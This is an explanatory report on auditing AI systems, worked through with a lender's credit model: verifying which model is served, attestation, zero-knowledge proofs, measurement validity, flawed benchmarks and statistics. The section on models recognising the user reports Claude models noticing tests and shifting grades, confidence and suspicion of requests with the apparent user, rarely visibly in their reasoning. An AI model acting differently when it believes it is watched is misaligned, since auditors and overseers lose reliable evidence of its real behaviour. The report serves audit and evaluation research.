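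Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, turns this into a test that an auditor could apply in three steps. Two versions are the same system if they have:

1. the same function, which for most high-risk systems means the same intended purpose;
2. the same trustworthiness profile, meaning the documented requirements that define proper functioning, with their metrics and thresholds;
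3. the same trustworthiness level, a combined score for how well the system meets those requirements at the time.

If any step fails, evidence about one version does not carry over to the other.

Suppose the lender retrains its model each month on the latest repayments. Every weight may change, but the purpose stays the same, and so does the profile if the lender keeps its metrics and thresholds. The third step is harder, because two versions will almost never be equally accurate. Ferrario proposes dividing the possible scores into a few broad bands, so that the provider considers a new assessment only when the system crosses into another band. More directly, the Act lets the lender describe the monthly retraining in its initial conformity assessment, including the data, the checks and the limits on acceptable results. An update within those limits is then a planned change and not a substantial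 modification.

However, the combined score can hide a decline on one dimension. Ferrario would tolerate such a decline temporarily if the other dimensions remain high, arguing that monitoring each one separately would set off too many alerts. A retrained model could then become more accurate while rejecting more women who would have repaid, and its score might stay in the same band. For legal requirements, the lender would do better to set a separate minimum for each and accept the extra alerts.

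Suppose the lender's documentation describes a model for approving or refusing loans, and the lender starts using the same predictions to set interest rates. The model is unchanged, but its purpose has changed in a way the conformity assessment didn't plan for. This is a substantial modification, so the lender legally has a new system. Comparing hashes therefore cannot settle whether two systems are legally the same, whether or not the hashes match.

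Even if the law regards all twelve monthly versions as one system, an accuracy figure from January applies only to January's weights. The lender needs to test each version separately before it can claim that the model now deciding on applications is accurate.

The same question arises for systems that run side by side. A supplier might sell one credit model to twelve lenders under different product names. If one lender finds that the model discriminates, do the other eleven have to fix theirs? Ferrario points out that the Act has no criterion for deciding this when a high-risk system, such as a credit model, is not part of a regulated product like a medical device. The three steps would supply one, although Ferrario presents them as a conceptual tool, not a validated procedure.

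### Comparing outputs with a reference model

Once the auditor knows which changes matter, the cheapest way to look for them is to compare the live system's outputs with those of a reference copy, the model that took the test. For the lender this is easy, because its model always gives the same prediction for the same data. The auditor reruns a random sample of logged applications on the reference copy and looks for mismatches. If a second model secretly handles a share ρ of the applications, a sample of *n* contains at least one of them with probability

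1 − (1 − ρ)ⁿ

An auditor can check whether a second model is also in use by rerunning a random sample of logged applications through the tested model and comparing its predictions with the logged ones. If the second model handles 10% of applications, a sample of 29 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If it handles 1%, the auditor needs about 300. The method assumes that the logged inputs are genuine and that the two models' predictions differ visibly.

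Chatbots are harder to check because they choose their words partly at random, so two honest answers to one question usually differ. Honest suppliers also run the same model with different settings. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test designed to allow for both. The auditor sends ordinary requests and uses a local copy of the advertised model to calculate how surprising each returned answer is:

z = Σ(*s* − *H*) ÷ √Σσ²

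The sums run over the tokens (words or parts of words) in the answer. For each token, *s* is the surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the advertised model gave it. *H* and σ² are the mean and variance of the surprisal that the model would produce at that point. Answers from the advertised model should score near zero. The auditor then finds the temperature (a setting for randomness) that best centres the scores of the whole batch, and counts the answers that still score above 3. If the count is higher than legitimate configurations of the model would normally produce, the auditor flags the supplier.

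The researchers tried this test on 26 honest services that offered one of two open models, and on simulated dishonest services built from real answers by other models. With 200 requests, the test wrongly flagged each honest service at most 6.9% of the time. When a cheaper model answered 10% of requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. One audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took two to eight minutes on a graphics processor (GPU). Two earlier tests, recalibrated to allow for the same variation among honest services, never detected the 10% substitution in the main comparisons.

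In one of the 16 settings, the substitute was an older release of the same model from an outside provider. The detection rate was 69% and the highest false alarm rate was 0.2%. By the formula from the first section, a reader who began 80% confident that the supplier was honest would be about 93% confident after a pass. But when the researchers took the older release from its developer's own platform, the test never detected the 10% substitution, even with 400 requests. After a pass, the reader would then still be about 80% confident.

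The test is also designed to allow some changes that could alter the result of a safety test, including different randomness settings, a default system prompt and lower-precision weights. A pass is therefore much stronger evidence of which model answered than of the settings it used. The auditor also needs the model's weights, which most outsiders cannot get when the model is secret, and has to send requests that the supplier cannot tell from a customer's.

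In *TOPLOC*, a cooperating supplier sends a fingerprint of the model's internal values along with the text, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. In the experiments, the fingerprints made it possible to detect every change of model, prompt or precision, with no false alarms. But checking a fingerprint requires the model's weights and the full prompt, and Song notes that customers of a closed model have neither.

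### Attestation by secure hardware

Some processors can report which software they are running, a process called attestation. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the chip. When the machine starts, a security component hashes each piece of software before it runs, and the chip signs the hashes. The auditor checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the hashes with those of the approved software. If that software also hashes the model's weights when it loads them, the signed report covers the model too. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes a design that Anthropic published with Pattern Labs in June 2025, in which a server releases keys only to a machine whose hashes match. Anthropic called the design a sketch from early research.

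To use attestation, the lender would load the tested model on such a machine and have the machine sign every decision with a key that never leaves it. Without those signatures, the lender could keep one attested machine to show the auditor and process applications on another. Attestation covers only what the machine measured, so if the approved software reads its cut-off score from an outside database, the lender can change the cut-off without changing any hash.

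The auditor now has to trust the chip instead of the lender's account of its software. According to Song, this means trusting the manufacturer's root keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to side channels, which are leaks of secrets through signals such as timing or power use. NVIDIA's security paper on its H100 chip puts sophisticated physical attacks out of scope, according to noze. This matters in an audit because the company under suspicion often has the machine in its own building.

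Attestation requires little extra computation, since the machine does each calculation only once and adds some hashes and signatures. The main drawback is that it ties the company to particular confidential-computing processors, and Song writes that the method does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, write the statement that a zero-knowledge proof establishes as

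C(*x*, *w*) = *y*

where C is the computation, *x* the public input, *y* the public output and *w* the secret, here the model's weights, which the auditor never sees. The lender would first publish a commitment to one set of weights. It would then prove that the committed weights, applied to these test loans, give this accuracy figure. Later it would prove that the same committed weights produced a given live decision. The auditor needs both proofs, because the first alone would be equally valid if a different model handled the applications.

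To build a proof, software rewrites the computation as additions and multiplications in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. Steps that do not fit this form, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, become lookups in a table of permitted inputs and outputs. The software then encodes the record of the whole calculation in polynomials, and the auditor's program checks them at random points. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree on at most a fraction *d*/*q* of the points, where *q* is the size of the field. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a field with about 2¹²⁴ elements for these checks, so a false record has almost no chance of passing. Counting every source of error, Solberg puts the chance of accepting a false proof at about 2⁻¹⁰³.

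The guarantee depends on standard cryptographic assumptions and correct software, so no one has to trust a chip or the company. The software still deserves scrutiny. Solberg reports that a proof checker has confirmed the mathematics of the protocol in Anthropic's FlashProve, while the programs that implement it are checked by ordinary testing.

### How long a proof takes

Proofs became practical for much larger models between 2025 and 2026. *ZKTorch* (2025) reports a proving time of 599 seconds for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, compared with 3,601 seconds for an earlier general-purpose system. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) reports under 25 seconds for the same model using zkGPT, a more specialised system. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives a time for zkLLM, a 2024 system, on a model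 with 7 billion parameters (weights). The figure for FlashProve comes from *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a rival method that has the same name as the model in the test.

| System | Model | Parameters | Computation | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKTorch, 2025 | GPT-2 | 117 million | One run of the model | 599 seconds |
| zkGPT, 2025 | GPT-2 | 117 million | One run of the model | Under 25 seconds |
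| zkLLM, 2024 | Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | One run of the model | 388 seconds |
| Sable, 2026 | Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | A sequence of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds |
| FlashProve, 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick | 400.7 billion, of which each token uses 16.15 billion | One next token after a 1,024-token prompt | 58.8 seconds |

The systems ran on different hardware and proved different amounts of work, so their times indicate only the order of magnitude and can't be used to rank them. Proving time also grows more slowly than model size. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proving how a company trained a model, a 104-fold increase in parameters increased proving time only 8.3-fold. But the time needed to commit to the weights grew roughly in proportion to model size, at about two minutes per billion parameters.

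A Sable proof still takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation it covers. Song reports 71 to 93 times for FlashProve, compared with a fast commercial-style setup reading the same prompt. This is affordable for a test. At Solberg's price of 6.4 cents per request of 4,096 tokens, proving 1,000 such requests would cost $64 and keep one GPU busy for about 26 hours. Proving every answer of a busy chatbot, however, would multiply its computing bill many times over. A supplier could instead commit to all its answers and prove a random few that the auditor picks afterwards. By the sampling formula above, 29 proofs, costing less than $2, would give a 95% chance of exposing a substitute that wrote 10% of the answers.

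The lender would probably pay much less, because credit models are usually far smaller than chatbots. Scaramuzza and colleagues, whose main example is financial risk models, list decision trees and linear models among the types that researchers have already verified this way. They recommend full zero-knowledge proofs for audits on demand, where cheaper methods cannot provide the same combination of secrecy and certainty.

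Another obstacle, besides speed, is that these proofs work with whole numbers, while most language models run on floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding can vary with the hardware and with how many requests the machine handles at once. Sable therefore produces proofs for a whole-number version of the model. On a standard text, this version's top-ranked next token matched the original's only 86.3% of the time. If the supplier tests this version but serves customers the original, the proof is valid but the tested system is still not the one in use. Solberg's remedy is to serve the whole-number version to customers as well. When handling 32 requests at once, the software for this produced text at 79% of the speed of a common 8-bit setup.

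Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of them would reveal the model's weights, so Solberg recommends the system for models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, but one commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches of proofs. By default, it also checks only one token of the reply.

Song's own system avoids the whole-number version by checking random pieces of the original computation and allowing for rounding. If a share σ of the work is bad, *k* random checks all miss it with probability (1 − σ)ᵏ. When half the work is bad, 105 checks leave a chance of 2⁻¹⁰⁵, and a cheat who tried 2⁶⁴ times would succeed with a probability of about 2⁻⁴¹. However, a supplier who skips slightly less than half of the work passes every time at the default settings. Lowering the threshold to a tenth would make each proof take about 6.6 times as much computation. The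 method is also slow, taking 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports sampled proofs for a model with 70 billion parameters, but the result comes from a single run.

### What a perfect proof leaves open

Even if a lender proves that one committed model was tested, achieved the stated accuracy and has made every prediction since, the proof covers only the calculation. It doesn't show that the inputs were true, so an applicant's income could still be wrong. It also doesn't cover what happens after the prediction, when a loan officer can override it. Nor does it show that the test was a good one, since the proof would be just as valid for a test on fifteen-year-old loans as for one on last year's.

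## Measurement validity: whether a test measures what is claimed

A lender can keep an unaltered log and prove which model it tested, but still have tested for the wrong property. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures. A construct is a property that nobody can observe directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness or a chatbot's honesty. Testers have to infer it from what they can observe, and the inference may be wrong.

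*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies measurement validity, an idea long familiar in psychology and education, to computer systems. It distinguishes validity from reliability, which means that repeated measurements of an unchanged thing give similar results. A model that rated teachers by their pupils' test results gave Tim Clifford, a New York teacher, 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much, so the scores were unreliable. But a reliable test can still be invalid, like a bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high.

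Developers of AI tests often publish them without evidence of validity. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 benchmarks for language models. More than half had a contested definition of what they measured or no definition, and slightly under half came with no argument or evidence that they were valid. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites the same review as finding that only 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

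### From concept to score

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, divide measurement into four levels. The background concept is everything people might mean by a word. The systematized concept is one explicit definition, which states what a tester would observe. The instrument is the procedure for observing it, such as a scoring rule or instructions for human annotators. The measurement is the resulting score.

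Their main example is a test of how often a chatbot demeans social groups. The testers first choose the groups and list the patterns that count, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease. They then write guidelines, train annotators to count the patterns, and add up the counts. If the list leaves out common slurs, the fault is in the definition, and better annotators would not fix it. Improving the definition would not fix a software bug that drops one pattern from the total, because that fault is in the instrument.

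Keeping the two debates apart also lets more people join in. Disabled people, for example, would not need to read any code to object that the definition overlooks the habit of calling them "inspirational". Wallach and colleagues complain that AI researchers often go straight from concept to instrument without defining the concept. Two well-known tests of stereotyping lacked such a definition, so the crowdworkers who helped to build them had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype.

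The lender's concept is "accurate". Suppose its staff define a default as three missed payments in the first year, and count a prediction as right if an approved borrower does not default. Their instrument is the repayment database and a program that counts correct predictions. Of the 60,000 approved borrowers, 54,000 avoid default, so the score is 90%. An auditor could dispute the definition because it ignores borrowers who default in the second year, or dispute the instrument if the database records renegotiated loans as paid on time.

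### Content, criterion, convergent and discriminant evidence

A test can mismeasure a property by covering too little of it or by picking up something else. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) uses terms from psychology, calling the first fault construct underrepresentation and the second construct-irrelevant variance. Testers look for both with several kinds of evidence, and the table sets these out much as *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) does.

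| Evidence | Question | For the lender's accuracy test |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover the whole property? | Does it include every type of loan and applicant, and every kind of error? |
| Criterion | Do scores go with an outside result that matters, at the same time (concurrent) or later (predictive)? | Do model versions with higher scores go on to lose less money? |
| Convergent | Do scores agree with other measures of the same or a similar property? | Does an independent test rank the model versions in the same order? |
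| Discriminant | Do scores stay apart from measures of different properties? | Does the score rise whenever the lender approves fewer people? If so, it partly measures caution. |

Some disciplines treat content and criterion validity as separate from construct validity, while others count them as parts of it. Jacobs and Wallach describe seven aspects of construct validity, including whether the results look plausible and how their use affects people.

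Several kinds of evidence can expose the same fault. Some American health programmes give extra help to patients with complex needs. They chose these patients using software that predicted each person's future medical costs, assuming that people with greater needs cost more. Obermeyer and colleagues, whose study Jacobs and Wallach discuss, found that only 18% of the patients one model selected were Black, although Black Americans are in worse health on average. Black and white patients with the same predicted costs also differed in health. The cause was access to care, because a sick person who cannot get treatment costs little. The software could have predicted costs perfectly and still chosen the wrong patients, so checking its predictions against actual costs would not have found the problem.

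Chatbot tests often cover too narrow a range of what users ask. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) collected questions that people asked to find out whether they were talking to an AI. These varied far more in meaning than a set of machine-written questions, even when only direct questions were compared. A developer who tests only with machine-written questions will therefore underestimate how varied real use is.

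### The 40,000 applicants the lender refused

The lender's test leaves out much of what it should cover, because the lender has no repayment data for the 40,000 applicants it refused. Everyone the model wrongly refused is in this group, so the test cannot count any of those errors. As Wallach and colleagues point out, the population and the sampling method help determine what a measurement means and how far it generalises.

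Suppose the lender nevertheless claimed 90% accuracy for all 100,000 applicants. If all 40,000 refused applicants would have defaulted, the model was right about 94,000 people. If none of them would have, it was right about only 54,000. The lender's records are therefore consistent with any accuracy from 54% to 94%. The lender can't assume that the refused applicants would have repaid as often as the approved ones, because the model rated them as riskier. Another year of data on approved borrowers would not narrow this range.

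The lender could narrow the range by lending to a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse. If it lent to 500 of them and 150 defaulted, then, ignoring sampling error, about 30% of the 40,000 refused applicants, or 12,000 people, would have defaulted and 28,000 would have repaid. This experiment costs money, though the lender could keep the loans small. A cheaper source is a credit bureau, which may have records of how refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders. But those lenders also chose whom to accept and may have offered different terms, so these borrowers are not a fair sample of the 40,000.

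The new estimate also reveals a problem with the definition, under which the lender would do better with no model. The model was right about 54,000 approved borrowers and 12,000 refused applicants, or 66% of the 100,000 applicants. A lender that approved everyone would have been right about 82%, because only 18,000 applicants would have defaulted.

Yet the model may be well worth using. If a repaid loan earns €100 and a default loses €500, approving everyone would lose €800,000, while following the model would earn €2.4 million. The count is misleading because it treats a wrong refusal and an unpaid loan as equally serious. It also reduces each predicted probability to a yes or no. If the model had given the 500 sampled applicants an average default risk of 30%, that estimate would have been right for the group, even though most of them repaid. A definition that compares predicted risks with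 actual default rates suits the lender's claim better, but it also requires data on the people the lender refused.

### What 56 AI benchmarks measure

Chatbot test scores often can't be checked against a known outcome, such as whether a loan was repaid, because nobody can look up how biased a model really is. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) instead compares tests with one another. If two tests both measure bias, models that do well on one should also do well on the other, and the two rankings should match each other more closely than either matches the ranking on a reasoning test.

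The researchers ran 53 models from 31 model families on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety, using at most 1,000 questions from each. They sorted the benchmarks into 11 groups by what their creators said they measured, such as reasoning, bias or refusal (declining harmful requests). Before comparing results, they dropped eight benchmarks. On four, the best models scored barely higher than the median model. On the other four, the ranking depended on whether models followed the expected answer format. One of these required one-word answers, although 52 of its 1,000 questions needed two words, and 47 of the 53 models scored zero on all 52.

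For each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks, the researchers ranked the models on both and calculated the Spearman correlation. When no models tie, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² ÷ [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. The result is 1 if both tests put the models in the same order, around 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. If two tests rank five models identically except that the top two swap places and so do the bottom two, ρ is 0.8.

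Capability tests with the same label agreed consistently, but safety tests with the same label often did not. Among tests of refusal, bias and safety detection (recognising unsafe text), many pairs had correlations near or below zero. A model could therefore rank high on one refusal test and low on another, and a developer could choose which result to publish.

The researchers also tried to predict which questions a model would get right, first from one ability score shared by two tests and then from a separate score for each. For pairs of tests with the same label, separate scores improved the predictions by an average of 0.012 for capability tests and 0.032 for safety tests, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Both gains are small, but the larger one also suggests that safety tests with the same label have less in common than capability tests do.

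Agreement between tests with different labels is also a warning sign. Reasoning tests correlated about as strongly with knowledge tests as with one another, so a company that reports separate scores for the two may be reporting one ability twice. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with one another, in some cases negatively. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 100 critiques, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) mention the related worry of "safetywashing", in which a developer could pass off a general gain in ability as progress on safety.

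The clearest case is BBQ, a test of social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, by an average of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). Developers of recent commercial models often publish BBQ accuracy as their only result on bias, so a buyer may mistake good reasoning for fairness.

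Benchmarks with the same format also tended to agree, and in a joint analysis a shared format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. The effect was strongest for tests in which a language model scores the answers. When the researchers classified format only by whether a language model did the scoring, a shared concept no longer predicted agreement.

Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the safety tests are badly made. Benchmark creators often leave their concepts vague, and tests can agree poorly because they use different but valid definitions. One refusal test might concentrate on weapons and another on privacy, and a model could reasonably do well on only one. Doctors find the Apgar score for newborn babies useful even though the five signs it adds up need not be correlated. The study also did not remove the effect of general ability, which may raise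 scores on many tests at once. Its findings did hold separately for models from before and after October 2024. The method also detected a real difference between tests of refusal and tests of over-refusal (declining harmless requests), which ranked models in nearly opposite orders, as their designers would expect.

High agreement between two tests does not prove that either is valid. Jacobs and Wallach note that COMPAS, the American tool for predicting reoffending, counts a new arrest as a new crime. Its scores would probably agree with those of any other tool that does the same, but both would miss crimes that led to no arrest and count false arrests as crimes. An auditor therefore needs to know how a benchmark defines what it measures, as well as its label, and should check whether a test with a different format gives similar results.

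### A model's score is not the system's score

Tests of individual parts can miss failures in how those parts work together. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) attributes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, largely to such failures. Boeing had changed the control software without adequate review, and pilots had not been trained to handle the resulting errors.

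Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents and found 58 on audits that examine how the parts of an AI system fit together. Even in these, many authors presented a model's accuracy as the performance of the whole system. In one audit of systems for diagnosing melanoma, a skin cancer, the auditors measured only the model, using figures such as the share of cancers it caught. A patient's outcome also depends on the quality of the photograph and on whether the doctor follows the model's advice. The confusion is probably at least as common in other audits, because the reviewers selected documents that covered more than the model. Their search ended in November 2024, so newer audits may be better.

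Misleading data can also make a correct calculation produce a wrong result. Britain's Universal Credit benefits system calculated claimants' monthly income over a rolling one-month period. Jacobs and Wallach cite a Human Rights Watch report that someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and lose benefits as a result. If the lender's income check made the same mistake, testing the lender's model on carefully cleaned data would not reveal it.

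Suppose loan officers override 2,000 of the 40,000 refusals, and do so more often for men than for equally risky women. The model's accuracy would not change, but the lender would now be treating women worse. To support a claim about its decisions, the lender has to test the final decisions that applicants receive.

### Faulty answer keys and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified was for some time the standard test of AI programming. It contains 500 tasks from real software projects. A model reads a problem description and changes the code, and automatic tests check the result. OpenAI released the set in August 2024 after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the set and advised other developers to do the same.

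OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a detail that the task description never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features that the description left out. The percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI had picked tasks that its model often failed. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500.

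Models had also seen some of the answers, because the tasks come from public code, which developers use for training. OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks, and Google's model did so for one task when given only the task's identification number. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible.

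Faulty tests make models look worse than they are, while leaked answers make them look better. The two errors do not reliably cancel out, and their sizes differ from model to model, so adding or subtracting a fixed amount cannot correct the scores.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but retracted the recommendation less than five months later. The retraction came in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too. Some of its tests were so limited that incomplete fixes could pass. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. OpenAI has a commercial interest in which tests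 people trust, but an outside group, Epoch AI, shares its doubts about SWE-bench Verified and labels the test "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified*.

A total score, such as 90%, does not reveal faults like these. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that developers should publish every question, the test conditions, and each model's answer and score. The lender's auditor should ask for the equivalent, a file with one line per loan. With that file, the auditor can check whether any test loans were also in the training data and compare a sample of recorded defaults with the borrowers' bank statements.

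### Models that recognise the user

Auditors who rely on a test also assume that the system behaves the same way outside it. Language models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded, "I think you're testing me", during a test of whether it would flatter a user's political views. More recent evidence suggests that a model's behaviour can also depend on who appears to be asking.

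In a study that the nonprofit lab Transluce published in August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave two Claude models the same tasks under 280 user identities. The identities were split equally among well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. The models learned the user's name, email address and background from the kind of files a coding assistant normally sees. Each model had to predict its own behaviour in a dilemma, estimate its chance of solving a hard problem, grade an answer, and respond to a borderline harmful request.

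The average differences were small but statistically clear. When the user appeared to be a well-known AI figure, the models were 1.4 percentage points less confident that they would act as they had said, and gave grades 0.11 points lower out of 10. The effects were larger for some individuals. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, confidence fell by 5 points, and the model was 7.3 points less likely to treat a borderline request as suspicious. Of 24 models from six families, 22 reported lower confidence with Askell than with ordinary users, and the drop was statistically significant for 16 of them.

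Auditors often use invented names and companies in their tests, so they could miss behaviour that appears only with real, recognisable people. Invented users who worked for an AI company also shifted the results slightly in the same direction, so an auditor's email address might matter even if the model does not recognise the auditor's name. Reading the model's written reasoning is little help in detecting these effects, since the newest GPT and Claude models mentioned the user's identity in under 3% of their reasoning traces when the user appeared to be Askell, compared with 64% for the older model GLM-4.6.

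Zhong and colleagues found nothing obviously harmful in the behaviour they tested. A shift of one or two points would change an audit's conclusion only for a model close to the threshold. Differences between ordinary users may matter more in practice. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara tested whether truthfulness and refusal rates depended on the user's English proficiency, education and country of origin. They found that vulnerable users fared worse.

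Auditors have not agreed on a remedy. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, as saying that auditors need to sample a model when it "doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and took part in its study, objects that a random sample of everyday use does not let auditors anticipate new problems. An auditor can at least repeat each test under several identities and report how much the results vary.

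The lender's credit model has no information about who is asking, but the loan officers know when an auditor is visiting and may follow the rules more carefully that week. The auditor should therefore examine decisions the officers made before the visit was announced.

### A narrower claim for the lender

Jacobs and Wallach call validity "always a matter of degree", and an auditor who required a perfectly valid test could never reach a conclusion. An imperfect test can still support a claim that is narrow enough, and sometimes its known faults strengthen the evidence. Suppose a new model scored 20% on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's o3 consistently solved the 362 tasks outside the audit, so those tasks are solvable, and any leaked answers would only have raised the new model's score. The result would be good evidence that the model is a weak programmer, although a score of 90% would be poor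 evidence of strong programming ability.

Wallach and colleagues argue that flawed evaluations that "kind of work" are no longer enough now that people use AI in so many settings. They also argue that a measure valid for one purpose may not be valid for another, and that the standard of evidence should rise with the stakes. Narrowing a claim can also make it less useful. For example, a statement about 500 old programming tasks is easy to defend but may not help someone choosing a model for next year's work.

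The lender currently claims that its predictions are accurate. Its test supports something closer to this:

> Version 7 of the model approved 60,000 of the 100,000 people who applied in 2024. Of those borrowers, 54,000 (90%) missed fewer than three payments in their first year. The 90% figure does not cover the 40,000 people refused, defaults after the first year, or decisions that loan officers changed.

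If the lender runs the experiment with 500 refused applicants, it can also claim that about 30% of such people would probably default, and compare that share with the model's predictions. To make a claim about next year's borrowers, the lender would also have to argue that they and the economy will resemble those of 2024.

Whether the narrower claim is useful depends on the reader. A bank that buys the lender's loans takes on only approved borrowers, so the missing 40,000 matter little to it, and its main worry would be defaults after the first year. An applicants' association wants to know how many people the lender wrongly turned away, and the 90% figure provides no evidence of that.

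## Calibration of models, graders and auditors

Calibration is agreement between what an instrument reports and a trusted reference. In an AI audit, the instrument can be the model, checked against later outcomes; a program that grades the model's answers, checked against human markers; or the auditor, checked against systems with known faults. These comparisons mean little until the auditor knows how far two figures can differ by chance.

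### Sampling error

The lender's experiment with refused applicants gave a default rate of 30%, from 150 defaults among 500 people. Another random 500 would have given a slightly different figure. For a proportion *p* from *n* independent cases, the standard error measures the typical size of this variation:

standard error = √[*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*]

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate. If the lender repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate. Here the standard error is 2 percentage points, so the interval runs from 26% to 34%. Between 10,400 and 13,600 of the 40,000 refused applicants would probably have defaulted. Halving the width of that range would take four times as many loans.

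The formula is unreliable for small tests, which are common because expert-written questions are expensive. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated 80,000 sets of test results from models whose true accuracy they knew. With 100 questions, the standard 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If a model answers all 20 questions in a test correctly, *p*(1 − *p*) is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, wrongly implying that the model's accuracy is certain to be 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which in this case extends from 84% to 100%.

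The formula also assumes that cases are independent. Borrowers who work at the same factory may all default when it closes, and ten questions about one passage of text give an auditor less information than ten about separate passages. A language model's answers can also vary between identical runs. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) reports that, with the randomness setting at zero, one model's answers switched between right and wrong on 8% of questions when the same test was rerun.

 

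According to ExecutiveGov, draft guidance from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation recommends that evaluators report confidence intervals or standard errors. Researchers at NIST, the US standards agency, warned in February 2026 that some ways of computing benchmark scores give invalid estimates of uncertainty.

### When a test finds no failures

Suppose the lender also runs a chatbot that answers applicants' questions, and an auditor finds no seriously wrong answer in 300 independent trials. This result is compatible with a 1% failure rate, because a chatbot with that rate would still pass all 300 trials about 5% of the time. The arithmetic is the same as in the search for a hidden second credit model. In general, after *n* trials without a failure, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3 ÷ *n*.

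Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that never appeared in a drug trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that it also works for subgroups. If 60 of the auditor's 300 trials were in Spanish, the failure rate in Spanish could be as high as 5%.

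If the chatbot holds 100,000 conversations a year, a 1% failure rate means 1,000 seriously wrong answers. To lower the limit on the failure rate to one in 10,000, the auditor would need 30,000 clean trials. The trials would also have to differ, because 300 rewordings of one question are closer to one trial than to 300. If the auditor's grader catches only half of the bad answers, 300 clean results allow a failure rate of about 2% rather than 1%.

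### Predicted risks and actual defaults

A model's probabilities are calibrated if the events it rates at 5% happen about 5% of the time. Suppose the lender's model gave each of 1,000 approved borrowers a 5% risk of default, and 80 defaulted instead of the expected 50. If defaults are independent, the standard error of the number of defaults is √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or 6.9. The 30 extra defaults are more than four standard errors, an excess that would happen by chance less than once in 20,000 times if the model were calibrated. Eight defaults among 100 loans would be the same rate, but only 1.4 standard errors above the expected five, so the auditor could not conclude that the model was miscalibrated.

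The standard error of 6.9 assumes that defaults are independent, but in a recession many borrowers default together. If the correlation between any two borrowers' defaults were only 0.01, the standard error would rise to about 23, and 30 extra defaults would be unremarkable. The 5% prediction would still have been too low for that year, but the auditor would have less reason to expect the same error the next year. Checking several years of loans would help the auditor tell a faulty model from a bad year.

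An auditor can check calibration across all levels of risk by grouping loans by predicted risk and comparing each group's average predicted default rate with its actual default rate.

| Predicted risk | Loans | Expected defaults | Actual defaults | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 | 50 | 80 | 3 points too low |
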